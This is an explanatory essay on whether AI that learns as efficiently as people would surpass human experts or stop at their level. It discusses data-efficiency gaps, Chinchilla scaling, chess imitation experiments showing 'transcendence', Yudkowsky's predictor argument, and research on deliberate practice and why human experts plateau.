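# Would AI that learns as efficiently as people surpass experts or only match them?

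## What the question asks and how far AI is from human sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are very sample-efficient. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and a child learns to talk from a few years of hearing others talk. Current artificial intelligence (AI) is much less efficient than people are. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from more text than a person would come across in tens of thousands of childhoods.

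Researchers disagree about where this difference comes from and how soon it will go away. If it did go away, it is an open question whether AI would stop at the level of the best human experts or surpass them. An AI that needed no more cases than a medical student does might become a very good doctor and then stop improving. Or, given the cases from a thousand doctors' careers, it might become better than any doctor there has been.

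A system can learn chess, for example, in two quite different ways. One is to study a library of master games and learn to predict the master's move in each position, without being told who won. This is imitation, which means training a system to reproduce what people did or said, with no signal about whether it worked. The other is to start with only a board and the rules, play, lose, and change how it plays. The losses are outcome feedback, a signal of how well an action turned out. In other fields, the signal might be a passed test or a confirmed diagnosis. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on such a signal, makes a system repeat the actions that earned more reward. When the system's opponents are copies of itself, the method is called self-play.

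An extremely efficient imitator might need only a hundred games to learn to predict the master's moves. After that it has nothing left to learn, because its training counts any move the master did not play as an error, even a better one. (A copy can still end up somewhat better than the original, for instance by leaving out the master's occasional slips.) The other learner might be so inefficient that it needs ten million games to reach the strength of a club player, but nothing in its training signal would stop it at the master's level.

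How much data a learner needs is separate from what signal it learns from, and "as efficient as a person" specifies only the first. But efficiency affects which signals a learner can use. In many fields outcomes are scarce. Someone who starts companies for a living, for example, sees only a handful of them succeed or fail. A learner with human efficiency could learn from so few outcomes, but one that needs a million could not.

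### Why experts might stop where they do

The expert ceiling is the highest level that human experts in a field reach. Whether an AI that learns as efficiently as people and has many careers' worth of experience would stop there too depends on what stops human experts from improving further. There are at least five possible explanations.

1. One lifetime may hold too little experience. A surgeon who is still improving at sixty-five retires anyway. If this is the cause, the AI passes the experts simply by continuing along the same curve. Current models already get exposure on this scale. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), no human lifespan has room for the quantity and breadth of their training.
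2. Expert judgement may be inconsistent. A radiologist who reads the same scan on Monday and again on Friday may give two answers. Here an AI could beat its teachers by imitation alone, since averaging over many judgements removes the scatter. The gain ends at what the experts would say if they were perfectly consistent, and any error that they all share stays in.
3. Feedback may be missing or late. A parole board can find out what became of the prisoners it released, and never what the others would have done. More careers of the same kind add little in this case, and the AI stalls about where people do until somebody collects the missing outcomes.
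4. Human memory and thinking speed may be the limit. A chess player can look only so many moves ahead before the clock runs out. An AI with more memory and faster calculation would go past, and it might do so with no more experience than the experts had.
5. The task may have nothing more to give. Perfect play at noughts and crosses ends in a draw, and nobody can call a fair coin more than half the time. The AI matches the best people and never passes them.

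Missing feedback produces a plateau, a stretch without improvement that a better method or better feedback could end. The limits of the human brain and of the task are asymptotes, which further practice cannot pass. Plateaus and asymptotes both look like a flat line on a graph of skill against years of practice. Several causes can also operate at once in the same field, which makes it hard to tell what is causing a ceiling.

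### The size of the gap

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million words between birth and adulthood. (Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years gives 210 million.) Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Patel treats the two units as roughly equal. Frontier models, the most capable of the day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold", which fits the upper part of his range.

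Patel finds the same pattern outside text. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even counting the sixteen years of physical experience beforehand, he estimates that this is a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems have needed. People learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one. The gap persists after a language model has been pretrained on trillions of tokens. In the reinforcement learning that follows, developers have the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

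The text ratio compares how much data each learner took in. It would equal the gap in sample efficiency only if both had ended up with the same skills, but the trillions of tokens gave a frontier model far more than one person's education, including dozens of languages and a working knowledge of law, chemistry and much else.

Patel answers two common objections. The first is that evolution did the equivalent of the model's training before the child was born. He replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) take up terabytes. The genome is too small to hold a trained brain, though it may well hold good settings for training one. The second objection is that children also take in data by seeing, hearing and touching. Patel estimates that including this data brings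 the total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the ratio to between a hundred and ten thousand. But he notes that people who grow up blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The essayist who writes as Gwern similarly observes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks, yet their fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) often remains normal. If general intelligence depended mostly on sensory data, losing much of that data should impair it more than this.

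### Why larger models alone do not close it

A more technical objection is that larger models need less data. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Patel puts current frontier models at around 5 trillion parameters, so perhaps models twenty or more times larger would learn as efficiently as people.

There is a formula to test this against. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then built a model called Chinchilla on the results, and the formula goes by its name. It gives the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so that lower is better:

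L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to their training runs and got a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Training compute is proportional to model size N times dataset size D, so making the model 1 per cent larger and the dataset 1 per cent smaller uses about the same compute. If compute is already divided between size and data in the best possible way, this change must leave the loss unchanged, or else a better division would exist. The larger size cuts the size penalty by 0.34 per cent, and the smaller dataset raises the data penalty by 0.28 per cent. For these to cancel, a times the size penalty must equal b times the data penalty,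 so the size penalty is b/a, or about 0.82, of the data penalty.

Now let N grow without limit. The size penalty disappears. The data penalty can rise to 1 + b/a = 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started, and since that penalty varies as 1/D^b, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to about ten. The result doesn't depend on the constants A, B and E or on the size of the original budget. By this formula, an infinitely large model trained on a person's 200 million tokens would do as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.7 billion, which is still thousands of times fewer than a frontier model trains on.

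The original fit of the constants had errors, but correcting them does not support the objection. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents too coarsely and that their fitting program had stopped too early. The unrounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, still give a factor of 8.5. The new exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main results hold under three different ways of counting a model's parameters. To get a factor of 50,000 from the formula with equal exponents, both would have to be about 0.064, less than a quarter of any fitted value of b.

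The formula itself is more open to doubt than its constants. In a LessWrong discussion of the same essay, titled *Scaling hypothesis 2* there, Gwern replied to Patel's argument by saying that Chinchilla describes only how to train one older kind of model on ordinary text with the least compute. Nobody was trying to save data, so the result gives at most a loose lower bound on how efficient such networks could be. This objection has some merit. The formula assumes a single pass through the data, and it assumes that model size and data contribute separately to the loss. The extrapolation to infinite size depends directly on the second assumption. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact, and that law predicts unseen runs more accurately in most of its comparisons.

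Some groups have since tried to train models on less data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used 200 million tokens, about as many as a person takes in, and set no limit on computation. With the standard recipe, making models larger helped only up to a point. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, meaning that it matched its training text so closely that it predicted new text less well. They addressed this by penalizing large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual and averaging the predictions of many separately trained models. In the limit of unlimited computation, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, used 100 million tokens. They made hundreds of passes over the same text, saved many versions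 of the model, trained each version partly on the predictions of the one before, and combined them. This method was about 12.9 times as data-efficient as an ordinary baseline.

These gains are real and came quickly, so Gwern is right that the Chinchilla formula is not a hard limit. But they amount to a factor of about ten, while the raw ratio is between four and six orders of magnitude. Even multiplying 12.9 by the 8.5 from infinite model size, which counts some of the improvement twice, gives only about 110.

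### Whether the gap is real

Samuel Knoche instead argued in a September 2026 LessWrong post, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, that most of the gap comes from bad comparisons.

Part of the argument is about priors, the expectations that a learner brings to a task. The teenager in the driving lesson is, in Knoche's words, "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". (Pretraining is the long first phase of a model's training, on general data, and fine-tuning is a short later phase on a particular task.) A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues suggests how much these expectations help. They disguised the things that players recognise on sight in a simple video game, such as ladders, keys and monsters. With the main cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Knoche adds that language models also learn fast once they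 have good expectations, and can often pick up a new notation from a single example in the prompt.

Patel had already accepted part of this but found it insufficient. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, whereas a pretrained model still needs the equivalent. They disagree partly about what counts as learning, since Knoche's example concerns what a model can do with material in front of it, while Patel's concerns skills it retains.

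Knoche's argument about size is easier to quantify. Developers pay for a model every time somebody uses it, so they prefer a small model trained on a huge corpus to a large model trained on less. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes the same incentive, and notes that repeating a dataset up to four times works almost as well as fresh text, though developers have little reason to do so while fresh text is plentiful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Chinchilla at 20 training tokens per parameter and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875. For a model so far from the best division between size and data, the size penalty is much larger than the data penalty, and removing it cuts the data needed by much more than a factor of 8.5. For LLaMA-3 8B's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula implies that infinite size would cut the data by a factor of about 80 with the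 unrounded Chinchilla constants and about 170 with the later fit. These numbers are rough because they stretch the formula well beyond the runs behind it. LLaMA-3 8B saw 75,000 times as much text as a person does, so Knoche's point accounts for a good share of the gap and leaves a factor of between about 450 and 1,000.

The remaining piece is learning inside a world model, a learned simulator in which a system can try out actions and practise on the predicted results. Knoche thinks that the brain does something similar and that developers have yet to apply it generally to language models, although game-playing systems that use it learn from amounts of play close to a person's. One commenter on the post objected to counting only the real games. If a chess program learns the rules from a hundred real games and then simulates forty million more, the forty million still matter for understanding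 what kind of learner it is. A person who replays a memory uses waking time to do it and could never fit in that many. Simulated games are useful to a developer who is short of real data, but they are much weaker evidence that the algorithm learns the way people do. Knoche expects most of these methods to gain sample efficiency by using more computation, so an AI with human efficiency might need a lot of computation per training example.

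Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI whom the post had criticised, replied that he agreed about the driving lesson but had been making another point. He argued that no known general-purpose learning algorithm could drive as well as a person after eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds followed by thirty hours in a car. If one could, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. His comparison gives the algorithm an equivalent of a human childhood, and he still expects the human to drive better. Knoche conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing but attributed much of the difficulty to hardware, because the network has to fit on the car's computer. With a much larger one, and about two years of varied driving experience, Knoche gave an existing type of world-model system a 60 per cent chance of driving as well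 as a human. Knoche's reply therefore accepts that some gap exists.

Byrnes also doubts that fast learning from the prompt goes very deep. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a language model whose training data contains no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, but whose prompt contains several textbooks on it. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because each concept rests on others that it also lacks, and its parameters do not change as it reads. A student would need weeks or months to learn the subject, but her brain would change along the way. One commenter replied that a model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning might make it good at this.

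Byrnes's most basic objection is to the term "sample efficiency". People often do things that nobody has done before, and he asks what the term could mean when there are no samples. His example is an AI that has to run a restaurant. Its developers would probably collect emails and files from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, but no human owner learned the trade that way. The person he was arguing with replied that wherever some learning takes place, one can still compare, at least loosely, how much a human and an AI learn from the same data. That seems right for any skill that somebody already has. But beyond what the best experts can do, there are no human examples, so a learner's only samples are its own attempts and their results.

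## What a pure imitator can achieve in theory

An imitator can outperform every expert it learned from, even though it has no examples of anything better than the best expert's work. This is possible because it learns from many people, who don't all make the same mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens and tested it on chess. They define transcendence as the imitator achieving a higher average score than the best single expert in its training data.

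### Copying a crowd and taking its vote

In their theory, k experts answer questions. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). For each training example, one expert, picked at random with equal chances, answers a question. The imitator has unlimited data and can learn any pattern, so it ends up with exactly the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

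A reward r(x, y) measures the quality of each answer, and R(f) is the average reward of someone who answers according to f. The imitator never sees the rewards. It transcends its experts if its average reward is higher than the largest of R(f_1), …, R(f_k).

If the imitator answers by drawing at random from the probabilities it has learned, this is impossible. Drawing from the average has the same effect as picking an expert at random and giving that expert's answer, so

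R(f̄) = [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ the largest R(f_i)

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. The proof already assumes unlimited data, so better sample efficiency doesn't help.

But an imitator doesn't have to draw at random. Models of this kind have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly they choose. At 1, a model draws from its learned probabilities unchanged, and near zero it always takes the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always taking the most likely option beats that expert. Always taking the most likely option amounts to holding a vote among the experts.

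Suppose that in every chess position the experts find the best move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of eight other moves at random, 5 per cent each. A model that picks each move as often as the experts do also scores 60 per cent. A model that always plays the experts' most common move scores 100 per cent, because that is the best move in every position. Now suppose the experts make the same tempting mistake 60 per cent of the time and find the best move 40 per cent of the time. The first model scores 40 per cent, and the second scores zero because the most common move is now the mistake.

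An imitator that always picks the experts' most common move can be right even when the experts choose the best move less than half the time. In a toy case like one from Zhang and colleagues, two experts each find the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make a mistake, always the same one for each expert but different between the two. Averaging their choices puts 40 per cent on the right move and 30 per cent on each mistake, so the imitator always picks the right move, although each expert is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

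A top-choice model's score is the share of questions on which the experts' most common answer is right. Suppose that 70 per cent of experts are right on each of four fifths of positions, and 20 per cent are right on each of the rest, where most make the same mistake. The experts average 60 per cent, while the model scores 80. Statistical models of clinicians showed the benefit of removing inconsistency decades earlier. Adding more experts of the same kind leaves the model at 80, because they make the same mistakes. The same limit appears in robotics. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, a 2025 paper on learning from imperfect demonstrations, describes an earlier method that makes a robot copy the most common behaviour among its human demonstrators, and notes that the method falls short when most of the demonstrations are not expert.

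### The chess experiment

An Elo rating measures a player's strength from their results, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The chess site Lichess uses a refinement of Elo called Glicko-2. Zhang and colleagues made three training sets from about a billion games that people played on Lichess in 2023, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a 50-million-parameter network, called a ChessFormer, on each set. The networks received each game only as a string of characters, without the rules, the positions of the pieces or the players' ratings. The result came at the end of each string, so it could not influence the prediction of the moves.

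Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three reduced strengths. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The network that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues checked where the improvement came from for the weakest of the three training sets. Compared with sampling at temperature 1, sampling at near-zero temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. The gain in winning chance was concentrated in a small number of positions, where it could exceed 5 points. These are probably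 the positions where weak players blunder.

Avoiding occasional blunders matters more over a whole game than on a single move. A player who blunders on one move in twenty gets through 40 moves without a blunder about 13 per cent of the time, while a player who blunders on one move in a hundred does so about 67 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a long proof or piece of code, so an imitator that differs from its teachers only in avoiding their slips could beat them by more on long tasks than on short ones.

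Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because voting removes only random slips. On their account, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with such slips added, but nearly all 1500-rated players lack whatever it takes to play at 2000, so a vote can't supply it. To check this, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times. Variety fell as the rating limit rose, as the explanation requires. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because two equally good openings count as variety just as two different blunders do, and positions that common come mostly from openings and endgames.

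Later matches count against another possible explanation for why all three networks finished near 1500, which is that a network this small, playing without sight of the board, cannot do better whoever it learns from. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) built a larger chess network and played it against several others. This network was 363 Elo points stronger than the ChessFormer that had learned from players rated up to 1500, but only 166 points stronger than Chess-GPT, which is the same size as that ChessFormer and also reads games as text. So networks of that smaller size and kind can apparently play about 200 points better than that ChessFormer did.

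The ratings need some caution. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites a chess network whose rating differed by some 600 points depending on whether it had played people or engines. Zhang and colleagues tested their networks only against an engine, after estimating the engine's strength on Lichess, and they report a gain of 500 points or less. But there is other evidence for the effect. In a blog post on *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) say they were inspired by an older network, Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently plays at around 1500.

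All these imitators learned from weak players. Badanin's project comes closest to testing imitation of the best players. The base network, with 210 million parameters, learned from 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or above. Further training on 26 million games, each with at least one player rated 2200 or above, brought its rating to 1890 on an engine's scale, which does not convert directly to human ratings. Badanin then made 14 versions, each trained further on the games of one elite player, including Garry Kasparov and Bobby Fischer. All of them stayed within 40 points of 1890. The version whose play shifted most towards that of its player, Hikaru Nakamura, lost the most strength.

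Nobody has yet shown an imitator of the world's best players beating them. Badanin was not trying to build a network of grandmaster strength, and these networks are far too weak to show whether an imitator could do it. A network would have to equal the elite players before voting could take it past them. Size may not be the main obstacle. *Chessformer* (2026), which is unrelated to Zhang's networks despite the name, notes that networks of this general type reach grandmaster strength without looking ahead when they learn from a strong engine. The network it refers to has 270 million parameters, not many more than Badanin's, but it learned from the engine's scores for the available moves, whereas a human game record shows only the move the player chose.

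Chess also departs from the theory because nearly every position after about move 15 is new, so there are no votes to count. The network instead has to treat similar positions alike and pool what people did in them. A more sample-efficient learner might do this better from the same games, so greater efficiency could bring an imitator closer to the result of a perfect vote, but not beyond it.

### Choosing and combining specialists

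Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two more ways for an imitator to beat its sources. They created a world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, connected by about 54,500 facts, such as who governs which country. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and wrote paragraphs about them, and a language model learned from the paragraphs.

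The first experiment also worked like a vote among the experts. Each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held a randomly chosen wrong belief about each of the others. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero, because on a typical question about 20 experts agreed on the right answer and the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. The experiment was designed to spread out the wrong beliefs, but Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it.

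Selecting the right specialist gets round this, provided that people write more about what they know. If most text about contracts comes from lawyers, a model that imitates text about contracts is mostly imitating lawyers. Theorem 2.1 in the paper states a condition for two experts, a and b. Let r_x(f_a) be the average quality of a's answers to question x, and g(a|x) the probability that an answer to x in the training data came from a. For the imitator to beat both experts, it must be true that, averaged over the test questions x,

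[r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0

In words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions where they are the better of the two.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor sit an exam that is half law and half medicine. Each gets 90 per cent in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, so each averages 60. If each wrote 80 per cent of the training text in their own field, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both kinds of question, and the condition holds. An imitator that samples from the text then scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent in both fields, which beats each expert's average of 60 even at temperature 1. The earlier impossibility proof doesn't apply here because it relies on every expert being equally likely to answer every question.

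The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and wrote most of the text on every topic, the product would be positive, but mixing in the doctor's answers would only lower the score.

In the simulated world, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a tenth or even a hundredth of all the knowledge. The model's accuracy was close to perfect when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own topics. Chatbots surpass any one person in the same way. Abreu and colleagues observe that a single chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. But in the exam example, the imitator scores 78 per cent in law, below the lawyer's 90. Selection produces a system that knows more overall than any person, but in each field it can at best equal the specialists it selects.

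Combining specialists' knowledge goes further, because the model then has to answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert knows who wrote a film, another knows which award that writer won, and the model is asked which award the film's writer won. A language model with a billion parameters learned the single facts, plus 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts. It then correctly answered 34 per cent of two-step questions in which each fact was known by a different expert. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20 per cent. Phrasing the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37 per cent, and letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised it to over 60 per cent.

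Abreu and colleagues reasoned that a learner biased toward simple solutions would combine facts once the two-step examples sufficiently outnumbered the single facts, because a general rule would then be simpler than memorising every example. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, the training data roughly met this condition, but the model still failed on most questions when it could not write out the steps. Writing them out splits each question into two that some expert could answer, so the model only has to select the right expert twice.

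### Predicting people and acting like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training demands more of an imitator than reproducing what experts do, even more cleanly or more broadly. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) Training rewards a language model for assigning a high probability to the exact next word, not for writing something human-like, and predicting a word can take more skill than writing it did.

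One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who made the page chose the primes and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky also argues that to predict which mistake you will make, a model must know you well and probably has to know the right answer too. He compares the model to an actress who can accurately play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

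Most of Yudkowsky's critics accepted his central point that training on prediction keeps rewarding greater skill after a model reaches human level, but they disputed what follows from it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* repeats Yudkowsky's argument against the common belief that a model can't surpass the smartest human writers.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a task can be extremely hard without making the systems trained on it clever. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a system trained on this game will just win a third of the time. Jan Kulveit, another safety researcher, similarly argued that a system with limited resources uses them where they most improve its predictions. People's random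 errors are not worth the effort of predicting. Their systematic errors are often easiest to predict by copying the process that produced them, and a system that does this has the same flaws as the people it imitates.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison with an actress fairly directly, using Maia-2, a chess network that predicts what players of a given rating will do, mistakes included. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when imitating a weak player but finds the best move when imitating a strong one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating Maia-2 was imitating. Retraining only the network's last layer, which turns the internal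 activity into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

So this actress does know more than the character she plays. But Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the experiment used only positions where it already found the best move when playing as a strong player. The experiment therefore could not recover more knowledge than Maia-2 already showed in that role. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that its successor, Maia-3, relies on deeper layers when it predicts stronger players, which hints that predicting weak players takes less computation than predicting strong ones. A proper test of Yudkowsky's claim would train a network on weak players only and check whether it had learned more about chess than they know. The ChessFormer that learned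 from players rated up to 1000 comes close to this, but voting is enough to explain its result.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called titotal imagined a very advanced GPT that had seen every human chess game and no computer games. titotal argued that it would become brilliant at predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves but would still lose badly to Stockfish, because Stockfish is built to play well. Tom Shlomi replied that many texts give the outcome first. If game records named the winner before the moves, one could start a new record by stating that White wins, and a good enough predictor would supply winning moves for White. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, which works on this principle and can do better than its best training example when prompted with a higher score. But Shlomi's method is not pure imitation, because labels that name the winner give the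 model outcome feedback about which side's play worked.

The same is true of the most appealing example on Yudkowsky's side. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical AI that has only the texts written up to 1601 and must predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe will enter in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that found them would predict his entries better, so training would favour it. Although Brahe wrote the journal, its numbers recorded observations of Mars and would have been the same whatever he believed. Training a model to predict his opinions about the planets would not have rewarded it for improving on them.

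Human writing contains a great deal of both human judgments and actual outcomes. Doctors' notes, for example, record what the doctor suspected and what the biopsy found. A language model trained on them learns partly to imitate doctors and partly to predict disease, so the limits of pure imitation don't strictly apply to it. It is less clear how much present models gain from this. If Anyone Builds It concedes that models trained on text looked "not quite there yet", and notes that models trained on records of orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

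### Knowledge nobody has

One way to find out would be to train a model on old texts and see whether it anticipates what people learned later. Several groups have built such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) finds that models whose training text stops at a fixed date are worse at predicting descriptions of historical events from around that date onwards. This is weak evidence about discovery, since most events after 1913 did not follow from anything in print before then. Scientific results are a fairer test, because the evidence for some of them was already available. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether a model trained only on texts up to 1911 could derive general relativity. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the developers of Talkie, a model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, want to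 find out whether larger versions can anticipate later discoveries and inventions.

An imitator could reach new knowledge without new data if it copied how people reason instead of what they concluded. To tell the two apart, Christiano suggested asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict how a person would think through the same question step by step. If the second method works better, the model is benefiting from reasoning steps it copied from people. A model that could take many more such steps than a person, with fewer mistakes, might reach conclusions that nobody has reached. The film-award questions are a very small example, since no expert in the simulation could have answered them.

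This route works only where known facts and methods are enough. Abreu and colleagues say that their three routes leave out the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Voting also can't correct a mistake that every expert makes, because no expert votes for the right answer.

A model can still produce a correct answer that appears nowhere in its training data, but recognising that answer is hard. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats discoveries as statements that are absent from the data but to which the model gives some probability. False statements that the model makes up also fit this description, and the paper proves that no clean boundary separates the two. Training by imitation rewards neither, since neither appears in the data. Kepler,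 who found the laws of planetary motion, also had many wrong ideas about the orbit of Mars, but he could discard them by checking them against Brahe's measurements.

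## Why human experts stop improving

Most professionals stop improving within a few years, even though they see some results of their work, which a pure imitator does not. A chess player learns who won each game, and a surgeon finds out which patients recovered.

### Habit and deliberate practice

The best-known explanation comes from K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied top performers. In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* (2006), he starts with everyday skills such as typing, tennis and driving. Beginners have to think about every action. With experience, they rarely make obvious mistakes and reach an acceptable level, often in less than 50 hours. The skill then becomes automatic. It takes little effort, but the person can no longer easily adjust it, and more repetition doesn't improve it. Ericsson thinks most professionals settle at an average level in this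 way and stay there for the rest of their careers.

People who keep improving do so through what Ericsson calls deliberate practice. They work on tasks slightly beyond what they can reliably do, get feedback on each attempt, and try again. A teacher usually chooses the tasks. Ericsson and two colleagues asked violinists at a Berlin music academy to keep diaries, and found that the best and the less accomplished all spent more than 50 hours a week on music. The best spent more of that time practising alone, working on goals their teachers had set. By age 20 they had practised over 10,000 hours, about 2,500 more than one less accomplished group and 5,000 more than another. In chess, hours of solitary study predict a player's strength better than the number of tournament games played.

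A teacher's feedback is only as good as the teacher's judgement. Coaches can often recognise a good performance that they could never give themselves, so their students can surpass them. But if everyone in a field shares a mistaken idea of good work, deliberate practice will reinforce that idea.

Ericsson also points out that the best performances have kept improving over the generations. Pianists and violinists now routinely play music that the best musicians of the nineteenth century thought unplayable, on instruments that have changed little. The organisers of the 1908 Olympics nearly banned the double somersault dive because they believed nobody could control it. Human biology can't have changed much in so short a time, so the earlier limits must have come mostly from the training methods of the day.

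### Ability and age

Ericsson and his colleagues went further and argued that differences in practice largely explain why some people end up better than others. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) reviews the evidence against this. Its main evidence is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of 88 earlier studies. If practice explained all of the variance in performance, people who had practised equally would perform equally well. In the meta-analysis, practice explained 14 per cent of the variance overall, and 24 per cent in games, 23 in music, 20 in sports, 5 in education and 1 in the professions.

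In a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, the players who had become masters reported practicing for between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to reach that level. If their recollections are accurate, they differed almost eightfold in sample efficiency.

Ericsson replied that 87 of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice properly. Hambrick and colleagues note that he had co-written several of them, including studies of darts, Scrabble and spelling contests, and had cited them as support for his theory. He had also changed his mind about whether a teacher must design the practice. Harwell, who was Ericsson's student, and Southwick, a collaborator, defend him in *Beyond 10,000 Hours* (2021), arguing that the meta-analyses counted mindless repetition together with targeted training, which would make good practice look less useful than it is.

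This is a reasonable complaint, but correcting for it doesn't change much. Miller and colleagues reanalysed the 88 studies and found a correlation with performance of 0.40 for deliberate practice and 0.21 for other kinds of practice. Hambrick and colleagues dispute how Miller's team sorted the studies. But even a correlation of 0.40 means deliberate practice explains only 16 per cent of the variance in performance.

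These percentages compare people with one another, so we can't infer from them whether a particular expert could improve further. Everyone in a group could double their skill with training while their ranking stayed the same. The 1 per cent figure for the professions is especially hard to interpret, because few professions offer anything like a violinist's daily practice. The figure could be low because practice does little for professionals, or because hardly any of them do it.

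Chess records make it possible to follow individuals through their careers. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared players' moves with those of a modern chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person. The dataset contained 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 professional games between 1890 and 2014, according to LMU Munich, Sunde's university. The 4,294 players were 20 world champions and their opponents, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

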